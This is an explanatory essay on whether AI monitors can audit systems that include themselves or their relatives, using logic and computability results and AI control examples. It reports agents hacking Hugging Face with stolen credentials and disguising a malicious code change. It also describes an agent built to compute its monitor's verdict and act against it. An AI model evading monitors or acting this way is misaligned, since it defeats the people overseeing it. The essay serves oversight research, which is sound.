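# Whether an AI monitor can audit a population of systems that includes itself or its own kind

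## What it means for a monitor to audit itself

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines and judges other AI systems. Companies that build advanced AI use monitors to check their own agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks such as writing software or training other models. A study by the AI governance institute GovAI, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, describes the usual arrangement. After an agent finishes its work, a second model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious for human reviewers to examine. The agent and the monitor can be related models. For example, OpenAI built the monitor for its internal coding agents on one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

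A self-audit is an audit whose population (the set of systems that its conclusion is about) includes the monitor, a copy of it or a close relative. "Audit" here covers three activities that *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats separately: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor can be among the systems it assesses at any of these stages.

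### The fleet

Suppose a company runs five agents, A1 to A5, and a monitor, M. The company asks M to report whether all six systems, including M itself, are sound. M can give each system a verdict of "sound", "flawed" or "undetermined". A system is sound if it does the work its operator assigned and stays within the operator's rules. M's assigned work is issuing verdicts, so M is sound if its verdicts are correct.

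The fleet claim therefore has six parts, and five of them look ordinary. For example, whether A3 deleted a file it was told to leave alone is a fact about A3, and nothing M writes will normally change it. The part about M is odd because M's soundness depends on its verdicts, including the one it is about to give.

### How much of the fleet is M

M, A1 and A2 run the same trained model with different instructions. A3 and A4 run other models from the same developer. A5 comes from a different developer, which used its own data and design.

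"M itself" can mean an instance, a set of weights or a family. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives usable definitions of all three. An instance is one running process together with its live context, the text it is currently working from. A second process that replays the same context is a different instance. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anything that runs on those numbers counts as the same system, wherever it runs. A family is a lineage of saved training stages, fine-tuned versions and successors. For auditing, it makes sense to widen the family to include any model that shares a developer, training data or design with M, since any of these could give the models a common flaw.

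The instance of M that gave a verdict can be hard to identify. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which entity in a language model would be the mind if there were one, distinguishes the physical instance (the hardware that runs the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation, on whatever hardware). A provider may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once, so the virtual instance is a better candidate than the physical one. But some services switch a conversation from one model to another partway through, so the monitor that began an audit may not be the one that finished it.

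If "itself" means the same instance, only one part of the fleet claim is about M. The rest, "A1 to A5 are sound", concerns other systems. The company could also start a second copy of the monitor, M′, to check M from the outside.

If "itself" means the same weights, M′ is the same system as M, and three of the six parts (those on M, A1 and A2) are about M. M, A1 and A2 can still behave differently. For example, A1 may have read a malicious web page that the others never saw. But if training left the model with a blind spot for some kind of sabotage, M has that blind spot when it reads A1's transcript, and M′ has it when it reads M's.

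If "self" includes M's whole family, five of the six parts of the audit are self-audits, and only A5 is outside the family. Removing M from the population barely helps, because the verdicts on A1 to A4 are still self-audits. How much this matters is an empirical question, because a shared developer makes a shared flaw more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

In 2026, investigators used an AI model to audit a group of agents that included copies of that model. In July, agents under test at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the nonprofit evaluator METR sent investigators to find out how. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and delegated most of the reading to agents that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about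 95% of the agents in the attack ran another OpenAI model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

### Contradiction, lack of evidence, distorted judgement

A self-audit can go wrong because no correct verdict exists, because a correct verdict exists but carries no information, or because M judges badly. People often treat all three problems as conflicts of interest, but they have different causes and remedies.

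Self-reference can produce a contradiction, as in the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) sets out the reasoning. If the sentence is true, then things are as it states, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it states, so it is true.

M can produce the same contradiction. Suppose M judges A1 to A5 correctly and then adds the verdict "M is flawed", where "flawed" means that at least one of M's verdicts is wrong. If this last verdict is correct, then one of M's verdicts is wrong, and it must be this one because the other five are right. If the last verdict is wrong, then M is flawed, so the verdict is correct. The contradiction depends on the other five verdicts being right. If M had misjudged A3, that mistake would make "M is flawed" correct.

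M could have avoided the contradiction by writing "sound". But if the agent A4 can learn in advance what M will report about it, and then does the opposite, both "sound" and "flawed" are wrong. This construction is the core of a diagonal argument.

Such cases threaten a demanding standard, under which M must answer "sound" for every sound system and "flawed" for every flawed one, and may never answer "undetermined". This includes systems that nobody has built yet, even ones that someone might design with M in mind. Companies measure something much weaker. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions, and check whether the monitor flags them. A monitor could catch 99% of those attacks and still face a case that it must get wrong, and the existence of such a case is no reason to expect a poor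 score on the rest. A monitor that may answer "undetermined" has to meet a weaker standard, which is to be right whenever it answers "sound" or "flawed".

When M writes "M is sound", no contradiction follows, but there is a lack of evidence. If M's other verdicts are all correct, this one could consistently be either correct or wrong, and logic doesn't favour either. The sentence "This sentence is true" is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example of self-reference without paradox, and there is nothing one could look up to settle whether it is true.

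Suppose the company starts out 90% confident that M is sound. A sound M reports "M is sound" 99 times in 100. A flawed M, which overlooks faults like its own, reports the same thing 98 times in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the odds of soundness by the ratio of those two rates. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 9.09 to 1, so confidence rises from 90% to 90.1%. If an outside examiner cleared a sound M just as often but a flawed M only 10 times in 100, its clearance would raise confidence from 90% to 98.9%.

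The difference comes from an outside anchor, a fact independent of M's judgement that the company can use to check M. Anchors vary in quality. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

The most familiar problem is distorted judgement, where M reaches the wrong verdict even though a correct one exists and the evidence for it is in the transcript. This can come from bias towards its own kind, from a shared failure (a flaw that makes several monitors miss the same cases), or from deliberate shielding of the agents. The investigators found no instance of deliberate shielding in the Hugging Face case, though METR could not rule it out. They did find that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacker had used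 stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent failed to state plainly that this was malicious. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where the agents were coordinating. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, likened this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

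The episode does not establish that the model was protecting related models, because a model that slips into the viewpoint of any transcript it reads would have made the same mistake about an unrelated one. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) rightly treats as separate questions whether a model can tell bad behaviour from good at all and whether it can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

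One way to tell which problem is present is to imagine replacing M with a flawless, unbiased reasoner. This would remove distorted judgement but not lack of evidence, since the reasoner's "I am sound" would be true, yet the company would have hardly any more reason to believe it than before. Contradiction would also remain, because no amount of skill produces a correct answer where none exists.

### Talking about a language, and proving as opposed to being true

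"Snow is white" is a statement about snow, while "'Snow is white' is a true sentence" is a statement about a sentence. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the meta-language. English serves as both, which is why people can write the liar sentence in it.

The fleet has the same two layers. A3's transcript is about files and servers, and M's verdict is about A3's transcript. No verdict can be about itself while the layers stay separate, and some designs keep them separate by giving every system a rank. The layers merge once M's verdicts go into the fleet's records and M has to judge those records.

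A second distinction is between provability and truth. A proof system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them, so precise that a machine can check each step. A statement is provable in the system if some sequence of permitted steps ends in it. It is true if things are as it describes. If an axiom is false, the system will prove falsehoods. It will also leave some truths unproved if it has too few axioms.

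Suppose the company requires M to attach a proof to each "sound" verdict. M delivers one for A3, and a checker confirms every step. The company now knows that A3's soundness is provable in M's system. To conclude that A3 is sound, it also needs the premise that whatever this system proves is true. That premise is the system's soundness statement, and the formal version of a self-audit is the question of whether the system can prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the paradoxes are restated in terms of proof and computation instead of truth, they become limits on what anyone can prove or compute.

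### Leaving the monitor out

The obvious remedy is to exclude M from the population it judges. The reasons for excluding it, the drawbacks of doing so and the cases where it is impossible need separate discussion.

The right remedy for a self-audit depends on the problem. To prevent contradiction, it is enough that no verdict depends on its own denial, and excluding the monitor's own instance from the audit may sometimes achieve that. If the monitor shares a blind spot with the systems it audits, the audit needs a judge with different weights, perhaps from another model family. If evidence is lacking, the audit needs an anchor, which a different judge may or may not provide. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an essay on AI systems that audit one another, argues that independence comes from the system around the model, through strict rules about what the auditor sees and when it may change its mind.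 For example, the auditor might revise a verdict when the audited party produces new evidence, but refuse when that party has only redescribed the same situation. Such rules are a good way to protect the monitor from influence, but they do less about a flaw in its weights, which remains under any arrangement.

Excluding M from the fleet it audits leaves M itself unaudited. The company can add a second monitor, N, to check M, but must then decide who checks N. If the exclusion extends to M's whole family, N must come from another developer, such as A5's, whose models may be weaker or may lack access to the transcripts. Giving up AI help altogether can be even less practical. METR judged that a similar investigation without it would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

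Sometimes excluding a monitor from judging itself does not remove the contradiction. Suppose M and N each judge only the other. M reports that N's verdict is correct, and N reports that M's verdict is wrong. If M is right, then N is right, so M is wrong. If M is wrong, then N's verdict is not correct, so M is not wrong. The contradiction returns even though neither monitor has judged itself. Logicians call this the postcard paradox, after a card with one such sentence on each side. A company can break the loop by withdrawing one of the two monitors, but not when every monitor able to do the job belongs to M's family.

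## Why no monitor can judge every system that can consult it

Taking M off the list of systems it audits does not help if a system still on the list can find out M's verdict before acting. Suppose A4 runs this program:

1. Obtain a copy of this program's own code.
2. Run M on that code and wait for the verdict.
3. If the verdict is "sound", delete a file that the rules protect. Otherwise, do the assigned work and keep to the rules.

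If M answers "sound", A4 deletes the file, so A4 is flawed. If M answers "flawed", A4 does its work, so A4 is sound. If M answers "undetermined", A4 also behaves well, so M's answer is not wrong but M has failed to recognise a sound system. If M runs forever without answering, A4 waits forever and never does its work, so A4 is flawed and M has not reported it. Whatever M does, it fails to meet the demanding standard of a right verdict on every system.

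The argument doesn't depend on how M works. If the company replaces M with a better monitor, someone can put the new monitor into step 2 and defeat it too.

Alan Turing used the same reasoning in the 1930s to show that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the proof. If such a program, H, existed, one could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when fed its own code. G then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about what G does when fed its own code.

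### How a program can refer to its own code

Step 1 of A4's program looks suspicious, because a program that contained its own full text as a quotation would have to be longer than itself.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that, for any computable procedure f with two inputs, x and y, there is a program n that, on every input y, does exactly what f does on n and y. A programmer can therefore write instructions that mention "the code of this program", and some program will carry them out with that phrase referring to its own code.

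The proof uses an operation called diag. Given the code x of a two-input program, diag(x) is the code of a one-input program that runs x with x itself as the first input. Let k be the code of a program that takes x and y and computes f(diag(x), y), and let n be diag(k). Running n on y means running k on k and y, by the definition of diag. By the definition of k, this computes f(diag(k), y), which is f(n, y).

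For A4, f(x, y) is "run M on x, then do the opposite of the verdict on task y". The program builds its own text from a shorter part, as programs that print their own code do, so it never has to contain a quotation of itself.

A real agent would rarely need the trick, since it can often read its own files. But the theorem shows that hiding an agent's files from it won't necessarily stop it from referring to itself.

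### From viruses to every kind of behaviour

Fred Cohen first applied the argument to malicious software in the 1980s. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, perhaps a changed one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) imagined a procedure D that reports whether any given program is a virus, and wrote a program, contradictory-virus, that runs D on itself. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D reports no virus, the program infects others, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so perfect virus detection is impossible. This was not the first impossibility result in computer security, as Cohen cites earlier work on simple protection systems that nobody can prove safe.

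Cohen also used the method to show that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. This matters to a monitor that has to recognise its own kind. Two variants of a virus, P1 and P2, each call D to check whether they are equivalent. If D returns yes, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they differ. If D returns no, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. Checking whether two agents run the same weights is much easier, because one can compare the files number by number.

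Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The recursion theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose an algorithm J decides the property. Let A be a program that has the property and B a program that lacks it. Let C be a program that runs J on C's own code. If J outputs "has it", C behaves like B, and if J outputs "lacks it", C behaves like A, so J is wrong about C in both cases.

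An agent's soundness is a property of this kind because it concerns what the agent does, and so is a monitor's, because it concerns the verdicts the monitor gives. So no algorithm can pick out the correct monitors from all possible monitors.

Some properties of the code itself can be checked directly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. M can likewise scan an agent's code for a call to M. But this won't reliably exclude agents like A4, because an agent could contain a disguised program that always gives the same verdicts as M, and by Rice's theorem no general method recognises all such programs.

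### What the contradiction needs

Four conditions have to hold together:

- M answers "sound" or "flawed" about every system.
- M's answers are all correct.
- The judged system can obtain or compute the verdict before it acts.
- The judged system is free to act against the verdict.

A monitor that may answer "undetermined" can be right every time it gives a definite verdict, for example by clearing only those agents it can prove sound. But there are some correct verdicts it cannot give. If M answers "undetermined" about A4, then A4 does its work and is sound. A second monitor, N, can correctly report this because A4 consults M and not N, but M cannot report it without making it false. N cannot judge every agent either, since someone can write another agent that consults N.

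Companies already accept some errors. In 1984, Cohen proposed doing the same for viruses, with a detector that could raise some false alarms and miss some viruses if it caught many. He suggested, among other things, reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, though he noted that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay under it.

The company can also keep the verdict from A4 until A4 has finished, as usually happens when a monitor reads transcripts afterwards. M then judges conduct that A4 can no longer change. But a verdict on past conduct may reveal little about future conduct. Cohen made a similar point about watching programs as they run. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself, and it does harm only on particular inputs. To stop the harm in time,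 a detector would have to judge those inputs in advance, which leads back to the original problem.

Withholding the verdict fails if A4 can work it out. A1 and A2 are best placed to predict the verdict because they run M's weights, so each can perform M's task on its own transcript and see what verdict it reaches. The prediction may be imperfect if M has instructions the agent doesn't know or if the company randomises M's verdicts, but an agent that predicts M most of the time can defeat it most of the time. A5, from another developer, would find this harder. The advantage of sharing M's weights here is separate from any bias or shared blind spots.

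A time limit can also prevent a system from reaching a verdict. Cohen discussed a sabotaged compiler that recognises when it is compiling a login program and inserts a secret way in. He suggested rewriting the login program so thoroughly that "the best AI program of the day" could not recognise it in the time the compiler took, which would mean the compiler had not recognised it either. Likewise, an agent that must act within a second cannot use a verdict that takes it an hour to compute.

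The theorem still holds, because it covers every possible program, including one that happens to contain a copy of M. Secrecy and time limits help by keeping such programs out of the actual fleet.

Finally, the company can remove A4's freedom to act against the verdict. Cohen describes a system that can only display files, so nothing that runs on it can infect anything, whatever a virus detector reports. A less drastic method is to have A4 commit to a specific action, submit that action to M, and let the company's software carry out exactly what M approved. A4 may learn the verdict, but it cannot then change the action. Approving A4 as a whole and then letting it choose its own actions gives up this protection.

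A4's freedom also creates no logical problem unless A4 uses it to contradict M. Suppose A4 behaved well if M called it "sound" and badly if M called it "flawed". Either verdict would be correct, but M would be causing A4's conduct rather than detecting it.

For a company planning an audit, then, the list of audited systems matters less than which systems can get a verdict in time to act on it. If M audits only A1 to A5 and A4 can compute M's verdicts, the contradiction remains. No contradiction arises when M audits its own decisions from last month, even though M is then in the population, because those decisions are on file and can't change in response to the verdict, though M may still judge them badly.

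### Monitors as part of the physical world

The results of Turing and Rice concern programs with no fixed limit on memory or running time. David Wolpert showed that a related limit applies however the monitor works, even if the world is finite or the monitor is more powerful than any computer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) introduced the framework, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) restated it more simply.

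Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. For each history u, the setup function X gives the device's configuration, including the question it has to answer, and the answer function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ be a fact with at least two possible values, such as whether A3 kept or deleted a file. The device weakly infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every history where X(u) = x, the device answers yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

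Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. With labels from the fleet, it looks like this:

| History | Setup | Answer | What A3 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | kept the file |
| b | 2 | no | kept the file |
| c | 1 | no | deleted the file |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Did A3 keep the file?" Setup 2 occurs only in b, where "no" is the correct answer to "Did A3 delete the file?" So the device weakly infers what A3 did. This requirement is very easy to meet, since Wolpert counts even a right answer reached by accident. That strengthens the impossibility results, because a device that cannot meet this requirement cannot meet a stricter one.

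No device can weakly infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup under which it correctly answers "Is your answer no?" Under that setup, it would answer yes exactly when its answer was no, so Y(u) = −Y(u). This is impossible because Y is always 1 or −1. The device can correctly answer "Is your answer yes?" because either answer is correct.

Wolpert's proof assumes nothing about computing power or the laws of physics, so it holds in a finite universe and for devices that can solve problems no computer can. It holds even when the device answers after the event it is asked about. The advice to delay M's verdict on A4 still stands, because the delay stops A4's action from depending on the verdict. Delay doesn't help in Wolpert's proof because the question there is about the device's answer itself.

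Some other device may well infer what the first one cannot, since Wolpert proves that for any fact Γ, some possible device infers it. Combining many devices under an overseer that picks the right one for each question does not remove the limit, because the whole collection, overseer included, is itself a device with an answer of its own that it cannot infer.

Wolpert also considers a device that marks another device's answers as right or wrong, which is close to a monitor's job. For any marker, he constructs a device that it cannot mark correctly. The constructed device always gives the same answer as the marker, but the question it is answering varies so that the marker is always mistaken. When the marker answers yes ("right"), the device is answering "Is the marker's answer no?", so its yes is wrong. When the marker answers no ("wrong"), the device is answering "Is the marker's answer yes?",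 so its no is right.

### Two monitors that watch each other

Suppose the company uses M and N to check each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so the setup of M doesn't restrict the setup of N. He proves that at most one of two distinguishable devices can weakly infer the other.

Suppose M and N can each judge the other. M must be able to answer "Is N's answer yes?", so it has a setup under which its answer always equals N's. N must be able to answer "Is M's answer no?", so it has a setup under which its answer is always the opposite of M's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, M's answer would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The postcard paradox has the same structure.

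Wolpert illustrates the proof with a grid of coloured particles, and a similar grid works for monitors. Each row is a setup of M, each column is a setup of N, and each cell is marked "same" or "different" according to whether the two answers match. To infer N, M needs one row marked entirely "same" and another marked entirely "different". Every column crosses both rows, so every column contains both words. N therefore cannot infer M, because it would need a column containing only one word.

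Therefore, in a group of devices, any two of which are distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others. Three monitors can form a ring, in which M infers N, N infers a third monitor and the third infers M, if any two of their setups can occur together but the setups of M and N determine the third's. If all three setups can combine freely, the ring fails, because M can be set to copy N's answer, N to copy the third monitor's and the third to negate M's, and these answers cannot all hold at once.

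The result for pairs still holds in a weaker form when devices can make errors. Wolpert scores a device on each question by the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one, using its best setup, and averages the scores. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. Suppose M and N each have two setups, and a separate, independent fair coin chooses the setup for each device. The product of their scores for inferring each other is then at most 1/4. Both can score 1/2, which means being right 75% of the time, but if M scores 1, N scores 0.

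These theorems concern the answers that M and N give in the same exchange. They do not prevent M and N from checking each other's answers from last month.

### What an observer can know about a whole that includes it

Breuer (1995) proved a different limit in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*. An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their evolution is deterministic or stochastic.

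A finite case shows why one might expect this. Suppose M's complete state consists of 10 bits, so M can be in 1,024 states. M together with one bit outside it can be in 2,048. Some state of M must therefore be compatible with two different states of the whole, and M's state at that moment doesn't determine which of the two is actual.

Breuer's limit rules out a complete and exact picture of the present, but an audit doesn't need one. To judge whether A3 deleted a file, M does not have to distinguish every possible state of A3's memory, let alone its own. The limit would matter to a company that demanded a full record of everything in the fleet, including M, at the moment of the audit, because the company would have to keep part of that record outside M.

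### How far the results reach

These theorems show that for every monitor there is some system it cannot judge correctly, but they do not show that any single system is beyond every monitor. Rice remarked in 1953 that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and Cohen that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, puts it as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen's sample virus, for example, marked infected files with 1234567 on the first line, so a program could refuse to run any file that began that way. An attacker could respond by changing the mark to 123456, and the defender would then need a new check.

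People disagree more about whether finite hardware changes this result. A monitor can judge every program that finishes a given task within a million steps by running each one for a million steps and watching. A program built to contradict this monitor would have to run the monitor first, which takes more than a million steps, so it would fall outside the class. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a broader proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems only as finite machines that are certain to stop, so that someone could in principle check them exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system can be checked, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation, but objects that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. That objection does not rule out a company checking its five particular agents in principle, as long as the agents do not change.

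Gumbau Mezquita's more worrying argument concerns systems that rewrite their own code. By a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive such a system's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that adding more levels of supervisors only moves the problem up.

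The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A company can choose a self-modifying system whose changes are easy to reason about, rather than certify an arbitrary one. For example, it could let A3 rewrite its planning methods while a fixed, separate program blocks any attempt to delete a protected file. The company could then prove that A3 will never delete the file, even as A3's behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita treats such shields as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair if a fully general system must be free to change anything about itself. But few operators need to grant that freedom, and the theorem does not rule out proofs about systems that lack it.

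Such a proof would cover one property of one agent, and file deletion is far simpler than overall soundness. The company would also have to trust the formal system in which it wrote the proof. If M and A3 both reason in that system, the company may want a proof, within the system, that the system is reliable. Löb's theorem sets a separate limit on such proofs.

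## Why a proof system cannot vouch for its equals

Suppose the company now requires M to prove that an action is safe before approving it. M writes its proofs in a fixed proof system, S. A second monitor, N, follows the same rule and also uses S. N reports that it has proved a certain action safe, and M has proved from N's code that N reports only proofs it has found. M still cannot conclude from this that the action is safe.

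N is M's equal here because both use S, whether N runs M's weights or comes from another developer. Replacing N with a monitor from an unrelated family therefore doesn't help if the new monitor also uses S.

### Löb's theorem

S has to be able to express claims about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough for this. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can assign each of them a number, and "P has a proof in S" becomes a claim about numbers. Logicians write this claim as □P. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □P, a sentence that S can use in its own proofs, from "S proves P", a remark that someone makes about S from outside.

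In this notation, the soundness statement of S is a list of sentences □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), one for each statement P. S is consistent if it has no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if a system S is consistent, contains basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then S cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. It shows that S can prove □P → P, the statement that P is true if S proves it, only when S can prove P itself.

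Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", that is, S is consistent. If S proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. Results of this kind are not in serious doubt. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) contains proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

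The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about provability in S:

- If S proves X, then S also proves □X, because checking a finished proof is a calculation that S can carry out.
- S proves that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y.
- S proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact expressed inside S.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. The construction is similar to the one that lets a program refer to its own code. L is equivalent, within S, to "if L is provable, then P". Now suppose that S proves □P → P. S can then prove each of these lines:

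| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | First fact, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Second fact, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Second fact, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Third fact |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the definition of L |
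| 10 | □L | First fact, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and S has proved P by line 11. If P is "A3 will never delete the protected file", the proof uses no information about A3 or the file except whatever went into proving the assumption.

### What M can do with N's report

Let P be "this action is safe", and let □P mean that S proves P. N's report lets M prove □P, but M needs to prove P, and the missing step is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, S proves that step only if S proves P. If N's report is right, S does prove P, because N found a proof. However, M has no general way to use this fact without obtaining the proof, so the report alone doesn't let M skip that work.

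M cannot adopt a general policy of relying on N either. To justify the policy in advance, M would have to prove □P → P for every action, including the dangerous ones, and S would then prove that every action is safe.

An engineer who believes that S is sound can conclude from N's report that the action is safe. M can't draw this conclusion, because its rule requires a proof in S, and the soundness of S can't be proved in S.

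### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem for AI systems that modify themselves or build their own replacements. It considers agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further similar agents, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

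Suppose M is to hand over its work to a successor, M₂, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same S. From M₂'s code, M can prove that M₂ will take an action only if S proves the action safe, but M needs to prove that M₂ will take an action only if the action is safe. Getting from the first claim to the second again requires □P → P, this time for every action M₂ might take.

This is harder than accepting a report from N, because M can ask N for its proof, while M₂ hasn't written its proofs yet. M could try to predict everything M₂ will do, but if it succeeded, it would hardly need M₂. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes the "Vingean principle" to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. This principle requires any account of trust between agents to allow for cases where the first agent cannot predict the second agent's choices. In those cases, the first agent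 has to rely on general facts about how the second one works.

One way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, but each successor can then prove less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle without this steady loss, though they wrote that these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle.

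Yudkowsky justified the demand for proofs on the grounds that small risks add up over a long series of modifications. For example, if each of 1,000 changes has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the system, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Proofs avoid this accumulation if their axioms are true, since valid steps from true axioms never lead to a falsehood. Testing each new version on sample problems does not provide this guarantee.

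### Weaver's four cases

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) distinguishes four situations in which a machine should be able to act but cannot justify acting.

The case of M and N is an example of naturalistic trust, which means trust in a prover that M finds or builds in its surroundings. In Weaver's version, M builds the other prover as an assistant. M knows exactly how the assistant reasons and knows beforehand how each check will come out, but it still has to fetch every proof and check it line by line.

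Reflective trust involves only M. Sometimes M can give a short proof that a proof of P exists, and even a procedure for writing that proof, but the proof is so long that M could never finish writing it. M has then proved □P but cannot prove P, so it cannot rely on its own future work.

Weaver notes that a small change to M's rule solves both problems. Whenever P licenses an action, the company lets □P license it too. M can then act on N's report, or on its own short proof that a long proof exists, without deriving P. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because M never proves □P → P. The company makes that step when it writes the rule, and the rule is safe if S is sound.

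Reflectively coherent trust concerns statements about every number. Suppose M may deploy A3 only if A3 will keep to its rules every day, and let P(n) be "A3 keeps to its rules on day n". M might prove that, for each n, S has a proof of P(n), but find no proof that P(n) holds for all n. The new licence covers a single proof about all days, but M has shown only that there is a separate proof for each day, so it still can't deploy A3.

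Weaver shows that no consistent system S of the relevant kind can prove "every P(n) is true" whenever it proves "each P(n) is provable". For example, let P(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". S can prove that each P(n) is provable by considering two cases. If n is not the number of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, so S proves P(n). If n is the number of such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). If S could then prove that every P(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

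In the case of disjunctive trust, M proves "P or □P" but cannot tell which. Suppose a damaged record shows that either A3 deleted only a spare copy, which would make the deletion safe (P), or N completed a proof that the deletion was safe (□P). M could act on a proof of P or a proof of □P, but it has neither. Letting M also act on proofs of □□P, □□□P and so on would not help, because M cannot prove any of those either.

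The obvious further repairs don't work. If the company tells M to ignore the □ symbols and treat "P or □P" as "P or P", this can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Removing the references to provability turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The company could also add to S a way to express "P is true", but this leads to the liar paradox if it applies to the enlarged system. If it applies only to the original system, M cannot use it to trust proofs that mention truth. Weaver's solution adds a notion of "assertible" statements, while *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes what it means for an agent to believe something.

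### Why M's caution makes some sense

M's refusal to trust its equals looks like a defect, but *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an essay from December 2013, gives a reason for it. A mathematician claims to have proved a theorem. Her proof is that her thesis advisor proved it, and her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor's proof is that his own advisor proved it, and so on for ever, in a world with an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, yet nobody has proved the theorem. (The procrastination paradox is a related problem in which every agent in an endless series leaves a task to the next.)

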